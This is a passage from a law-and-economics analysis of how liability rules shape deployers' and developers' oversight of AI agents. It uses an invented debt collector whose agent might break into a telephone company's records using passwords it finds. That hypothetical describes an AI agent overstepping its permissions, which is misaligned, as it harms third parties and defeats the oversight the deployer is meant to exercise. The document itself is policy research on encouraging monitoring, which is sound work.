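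Let *c* be a deployer's yearly cost of oversight, *p* the chance that the agent causes harm that year, *H* the size of the harm, and *D* what the deployer expects to pay if the harm happens. The deployer chooses the oversight that minimises *c* + *p* × *D*. The cost to society is *c* + *p* × *H*, because somebody bears the harm whether or not the deployer pays for it. Liability rules affect the deployer's choice by changing *D*.

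Suppose the debt-collection firm's agent might break into the telephone company's records and cause $2 million of harm. The firm has three options (all the figures are invented):

| Oversight | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Basic | $50,000 | 4% | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Full | $130,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $150,000 |

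Basic oversight might mean blocking most outside connections and logging what the agent does, while full oversight adds people who approve every risky step. Basic oversight is best for society, since it prevents $120,000 of expected harm for $50,000. Full oversight would cost another $80,000 and prevent only $60,000 more of expected harm.

### Rules that require a guilty mind

Under innocent agency and other rules that require intention, a firm that wants only addresses pays nothing if its agent breaks in to get them. Oversight would cost the firm money without reducing its liability, so it chooses none.

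A rule based on knowledge is worse, because a firm that doesn't watch its agent avoids learning what would make it liable. If basic oversight gives the firm a warning before half of the break-ins that still happen, and a court treats the warning as knowledge, basic oversight costs $50,000 plus half of $80,000, or $90,000 a year. No oversight still costs nothing. The doctrine of wilful blindness does little to help, since it requires a belief that the fact is highly probable, and a 10% chance is too low.

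Firms also worry about their reputations. If each break-in cost the firm more than about $833,000 in lost business, it would choose basic oversight even without liability. A bank might well lose that much, but a debt collector might not, because its clients may not care how it finds addresses.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a court that weighs costs against risks would require basic but not full oversight. The firm therefore expects to pay $200,000 in damages if it does nothing, but only $50,000 for basic oversight if it provides it. California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't change these figures, because the victim still has to prove carelessness.

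Under strict liability the firm pays for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's: $200,000, $130,000 and $150,000. It again chooses basic oversight and goes no further, because paying for an occasional break-in is cheaper than preventing it.

Both rules lead to the same oversight, but the telephone company bears the remaining $80,000 of expected harm in negligence, while the firm bears it under strict liability. A court applying strict liability only has to measure the loss, whereas in negligence it must also decide which precautions were worth taking. If the court wrongly demanded full oversight, the firm would pay $130,000 whether it complied or kept basic oversight and paid damages. If the court accepted a written policy that nobody followed, the firm would write the policy and do nothing more.

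### When victims cannot trace the harm

These calculations assume that every victim knows whom to sue, but some victims of the 2026 intrusions had not noticed them. Suppose instead that victims trace 30% of break-ins to the firm if it does not monitor its agent, and 90% if it does, because monitoring produces logs that victims can demand to see.

Under strict liability, the firm now expects to pay 30% of $200,000, or $60,000, if it does nothing. With basic oversight, it expects to pay $50,000 plus 90% of $80,000, or $122,000, so it stops overseeing its agent.

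Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, describe the same problem with human employees. A securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls deters some fraud, but the recordings also help the government prove the rest. In their example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government catches one in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government catches half of them. The firm expects one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it, on top of the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, had already proved this mathematically.

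The debt-collection firm is in a similar position, because it expects victims to trace a break-in to it in 3% of years with no oversight and in 3.6% of years with basic oversight. No general increase in damages can therefore make basic oversight its cheapest option. If courts multiplied all damages by 10/3, no oversight would cost the firm $200,000, basic oversight $290,000 and full oversight $190,000. The firm would then switch from no oversight to full oversight, which is more than it should do.

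The problem may be worse with AI agents because, unlike brokers, they do not fear punishment. A log that nobody reads only helps the victim sue afterwards. Monitoring reduces harm only if it stops the agent in time or leads somebody to correct it.

Under negligence, the firm still chooses basic oversight, which costs $50,000 and frees it from liability, because doing nothing would cost $60,000. If victims traced fewer than a quarter of the break-ins by unmonitored agents, doing nothing would cost less than basic oversight, and negligence would also fail to make the firm oversee its agents.

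### Discounts and surcharges

Courts could reward monitoring by reducing damages, but halving them would not be enough to make the firm monitor its agents. Basic oversight would then cost the firm $86,000 ($50,000 for the oversight and $36,000 in expected damages), which is still more than the $60,000 it expects to pay with no oversight. The discount would have to exceed 86% before oversight became the less expensive choice, and victims would then receive less than 14% of the full damages.

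Raising damages for unmonitored agents works better. The victim has a 30% chance of tracing the harm, so a firm that kept no watch and had to pay 10/3 of the harm when traced would expect to pay the full $200,000. Basic oversight, at $122,000, would then be cheaper. Damages of slightly more than double the harm would be enough to change the firm's choice.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend a combined rule of this kind. Firms that meet their duties to monitor, investigate and report would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, and firms that do not would pay more. With the debt collector's figures, a firm that monitors would pay $2.22 million for each break-in that a victim traced. One that does not would have to pay at least $6.67 million for its costs to match society's.

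American law already combines the two approaches. Federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991 reduce a company's fine if it has tried to prevent and detect crime, and Arlen (2022) describes an enforcement policy that rewards companies for reporting themselves and cooperating fully. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report. Judging by the debt collector's figures, a discount that looks generous may still be too small to give a company enough reason to do so.

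A surcharge has its own problems. A telephone company that received $6.67 million for a $2 million loss would have less reason to protect its passwords, so the state should perhaps take the excess. The court also has to estimate how many break-ins nobody traces, and the lack of tracing makes that hard. Hamdani and Klement add that very harsh penalties might discourage monitoring within professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose collapse they mention.

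Another solution is to make agents easier to trace without the deployer's help. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* discusses a proposal for agent identifiers, which would show that an AI agent was involved in an activity. If identifiers also led victims to the deployer in 90% of cases, with or without monitoring, doing nothing would cost the firm $180,000, so it would choose basic oversight. It would make the same choice even at 62%. A law-abiding debt collector would probably leave the identifier in place, though a thief would remove it.

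Strict liability is better at encouraging precautions that leave no evidence. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which do not affect the chance of detection, from policing measures, which do. Suppose the firm could spend $20,000 to block some connections, without keeping logs, and that this would reduce the chance of harm to 6%. If victims trace 30% of break-ins, the precaution and the expected liability would together cost the firm $56,000, slightly less than doing nothing. The firm would therefore block the connections but keep no record of what the agent did.

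### Who has to prove carelessness

A victim may know whom to sue but be unable to prove that the firm was careless. Suppose victims trace every break-in but can prove a lack of oversight in only one case in five, because the firm kept no records. Doing nothing then costs the firm $40,000 under an ordinary negligence rule, less than the $50,000 cost of basic oversight.

If the law reverses the burden of proof, as Japan and Germany do for people who supervise children, a firm without records loses every case. Doing nothing costs it $200,000 again, so it chooses basic oversight.

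The firm must also expect courts to accept a good defence, which the High Court did not do in the JR Tokai case. If courts rejected every defence, basic oversight would cost the firm $130,000, as under strict liability. That would still be cheaper than doing nothing if victims traced every break-in. But if victims traced 30% of break-ins without monitoring and 90% with it, the firm would stop monitoring if courts rejected more than about one good defence in seven.

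It can also be hard to show that better oversight would have prevented the harm. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical negligence, under which a doctor who reduced a patient's chance of recovery pays for the lost chance. Basic oversight would prevent six out of ten break-ins, so a firm without it would pay 60% of the harm from each break-in, or $1.2 million. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody can say what would have happened, but it weakens the incentive to oversee agents. If victims traced only 30% of break-ins, doing nothing would cost the firm $36,000, so the firm would not buy oversight.

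### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. The expected penalty can therefore be too low even if victims trace every accident and courts make no mistakes.

Suppose the debt-collection firm has $800,000. Under strict liability, doing nothing costs it 10% of that, or $80,000. Basic oversight costs $50,000 plus 4% of $800,000, or $82,000, so the firm does nothing. Under negligence, doing nothing still costs $80,000 but basic oversight costs only $50,000, so the firm chooses basic oversight. Negligence gives the stronger incentive because reasonable care removes the firm's liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely.

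With these figures, strict liability makes a firm oversee its agents if the firm has more than about $833,000 in assets, and negligence does so if it has more than $500,000. Neither rule works on a firm with less than $500,000. A law that capped damages at $800,000 would have the same effect on a richer firm as having only $800,000 in assets.

Shavell assumes that paying for care does not reduce the money available for damages. If the firm pays for oversight from its $800,000, it has only $750,000 left to lose, and both options cost exactly $80,000 under strict liability. Other economists have questioned his conclusion more generally. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, and *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan 2005) also argues that negligence may lead to less care.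 Negligence keeps its advantage in the debt collector's case, but a $2,000 difference in invented figures does not justify basing a law on it.

To stop companies from using subsidiaries with few assets to avoid liability, the law could follow Shavell's suggestion and also hold parties with more assets liable, such as a parent company, if they can control what the subsidiary does.

### Compulsory insurance

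Insurance can make a small firm bear the full cost of the harm. If the law requires the firm to insure against the full $2 million, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium will be $200,000 without oversight, $80,000 with basic oversight and $20,000 with full oversight. Once the firm adds the cost of oversight, its costs are the same as society's, and it chooses basic oversight.

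This works only if the insurer can see how well the firm oversees its agent. Otherwise the premium doesn't depend on the firm's precautions, so the firm takes none and the insurer charges $200,000. Compulsory insurance can then make things worse. Under strict liability, an uninsured firm with $1.5 million would choose basic oversight, because that would cost it $110,000, compared with $150,000 for doing nothing. If it were fully insured at a premium that didn't depend on its precautions, it would have no reason to take any. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of this danger.

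Insurers can check a physical safety device more easily than how well a company trains its staff. Similarly, an insurer can test whether an agent can reach the internet, but it will be harder to tell whether anybody reads the alerts. Logs would help, so insurance gives the firm a reason to keep them that it does not have under strict liability alone.

Few small firms would buy full cover voluntarily. A firm with $800,000 in assets, for example, would spend 60% of its premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. The law could instead require deployers to hold minimum assets, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may undesirably exclude some firms. A $2 million requirement would shut out the debt collector even if it could easily afford an $80,000 premium.

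Insurance does not solve the problem of untraced harm either. An insurer pays only when a victim makes a claim. If victims trace 30% of break-ins without monitoring and 90% with it, the fair premium is $60,000 for an unmonitored agent and $72,000 for a monitored one, so the firm pays more for being careful. Monitoring would lower the premium if the law also raised the damages for unmonitored agents enough.

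### Whether to use the agent at all

Even a careful firm may use an agent that isn't worth the risk. Suppose the agent earns the firm $100,000 a year before the cost of oversight. Even with the best oversight, it costs society $130,000, so it would be better if nobody used it.

Under a negligence rule, the firm would use the agent, because it would spend $50,000 of its $100,000 gain on oversight and keep the rest, leaving the telephone company with an expected loss of $80,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to cover that $80,000 as well and would lose $30,000 a year, so it would not use the agent. If the law required intention, the firm would run the agent without oversight, keep the whole $100,000 and cause $200,000 of expected harm.

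In his 1980 article, Shavell illustrates this with drivers. A driver who takes reasonable care and is liable only for negligence may drive on a whim, because he does not pay for the accidents that careful driving still causes. For the same reason, taxi fares will be too low and people will take too many taxis. Strict liability corrects both problems. It would similarly make a firm consider how many agents it runs as well as how carefully it runs each one.

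Strict liability has this advantage only if victims can find the firm and the firm can pay. If victims can trace only 30% of break-ins by unmonitored agents to the firm, it can still make $40,000 a year by using its agent without oversight. If the firm has only $800,000, it can make $20,000 a year without oversight. In both cases, strict liability leads the firm to use a harmful agent without watching it, which is the worst outcome for society.

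Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to confine strict liability to uncommon activities. If an agent causes more harm than it is worth, a thousand firms each running one do more damage than a single firm, so it would be odd to relax strict liability as the number of firms grows.

The main counterargument is that the firm may not receive all the benefits. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025), which applies this kind of economic analysis to AI, calls this problem benefit externalisation. For example, an agent's early mistakes may help the developer build a safer one. If the debt collector's agent brought other people $50,000 a year in such benefits, its total benefit would be $150,000, and strict liability would wrongly keep it out of use. But that is a better argument for a public subsidy than for leaving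 the loss with the telephone company, which gains nothing from the agent's use.

### Sharing liability between developer and deployer

In this example, the developer could also reduce the risk by spending $15,000 a year per customer to make the agent less likely to use passwords it finds. This would halve the chance of harm at every level of oversight. The best outcome would combine this change with basic oversight, at a total cost of $105,000: $15,000 for the change, $50,000 for the oversight and $40,000 in expected harm.

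Splitting the damages equally gives a worse result, though it looks fair. With the change in place, the deployer would pay $50,000 (half of $100,000) without oversight and $70,000 with basic oversight ($50,000 plus half of $40,000). It would drop the oversight because it would pay the whole cost but receive only half of the reduction in damages. The total cost would then rise to $115,000.

Shavell similarly proved that no liability rule based on how careful the injurer and victim were and how much harm resulted can make both choose the right level of activity, because for that each would have to bear the whole loss. The same problem applies to the telephone company, since it can protect its own passwords.

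Kolt's test divides liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. To apply it, a court could ask who had seen the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design or operation. Usually the developer controls the design and the deployer controls the permissions. The test therefore suggests a better arrangement, in which the deployer pays for the harm if it lacked basic oversight and the developer pays otherwise.

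The deployer now faces $100,000 in damages if it does not spend $50,000 on basic oversight, so it provides the oversight. The developer would pay $80,000 in damages without the change, but only $55,000 for the change and the remaining harm together, so it makes the change. It will probably add the $55,000 to its price, as Shavell's taxi drivers do with their fares. The agent will then cost the deployer $105,000 a year, so a firm that earns only $100,000 from it will not use it. The arrangement therefore corrects both how carefully firms use agents and how many they use, although the deployer is liable only for negligence.

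This rule's weakness is that the developer has little reason to discourage carelessness, because it pays nothing when its customer is careless. The law could fix this by letting the victim claim from the developer in every case, and letting the developer recover the money from a careless deployer. That would also protect victims when the deployer has no money. But if victims trace few of the break-ins by unmonitored agents, the deployer will again be tempted to stop monitoring its agents, and a surcharge would still be necessary.

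The standard of care can also affect who builds AI agents. Kolt observes that agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. If courts did the same for AI, a specialised medical or legal agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general one. Rich developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with less money and weaker safety testing.

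### Comparing the rules

The table shows which level of oversight the firm chooses under each rule, first with the original figures and then with one assumption changed at a time. It assumes that courts accept good defences and that insurers can check the firm's oversight.

| Rule | Original figures | Harm often untraced | Assets of $800,000 | Carelessness hard to prove | Agent earns only $100,000 |
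|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention or knowledge | None | None | None | None | Used without oversight |
| Negligence | Basic | Basic | Basic | None | Used with basic oversight |
| Negligence with reversed burden of proof | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic | Used with basic oversight |
| Strict liability | Basic | None | None | Basic | Not used |
| Strict liability with surcharge for unmonitored agents | Basic | Basic | None | Basic | Not used |
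| Strict liability with surcharge and compulsory insurance | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic | Not used |

Negligence with a reversed burden of proof is the best single, simple rule a legislature could choose to encourage oversight. Its only failure, in the last column, is that careful firms still use agents that are not worth the risk. Strict liability with a surcharge and compulsory insurance does best overall, but it requires the most from the state, which has to estimate how much harm goes untraced and make sure insurers inspect their customers.

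The ranking of the rules depends most on how much monitoring helps victims find the deployer. If victims trace 90% of break-ins by monitored agents, plain strict liability works as long as they also trace more than 61% of break-ins by unmonitored ones. Below 61%, it discourages monitoring, and it becomes the worst of the civil rules for a firm whose agent has already caused trouble that nobody noticed. The ranking depends next on whether the firm can pay the damages. If it can't, and victims rarely trace unmonitored agents, the surcharge is useless by itself. A firm with $800,000 whose victims trace 30% of break-ins expects to pay only $24,000 a year if it does not monitor, however high the damages. Ordinary negligence and a reversed burden of proof fail for the same reason.

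The model also assumes that firms minimise their costs. This is more plausible when the owners run the business. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study in which more than 95% of the firms convicted in American federal courts between 1984 and 1988 had only a few owners. In companies with many shareholders, the managers bear much of the burden of monitoring but do not pay the damages themselves. Coffee (2022) considers managers the people best able to monitor a company's behaviour and the least deterred by the law. Arlen and Kraakman also cite studies that found certain corporate crimes were more common where pay depended on short-term profits. A manager whose bonus depends on how many debtors the agent finds this quarter may ignore a 10% chance of harm even when the firm would not.

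All the civil rules in the table also require a victim who can claim for the loss, and the law often bars claims for purely financial loss. If the telephone company cannot recover any of its $2 million, *D* is zero under every one of these rules, and the debt-collection firm will save its $50,000.
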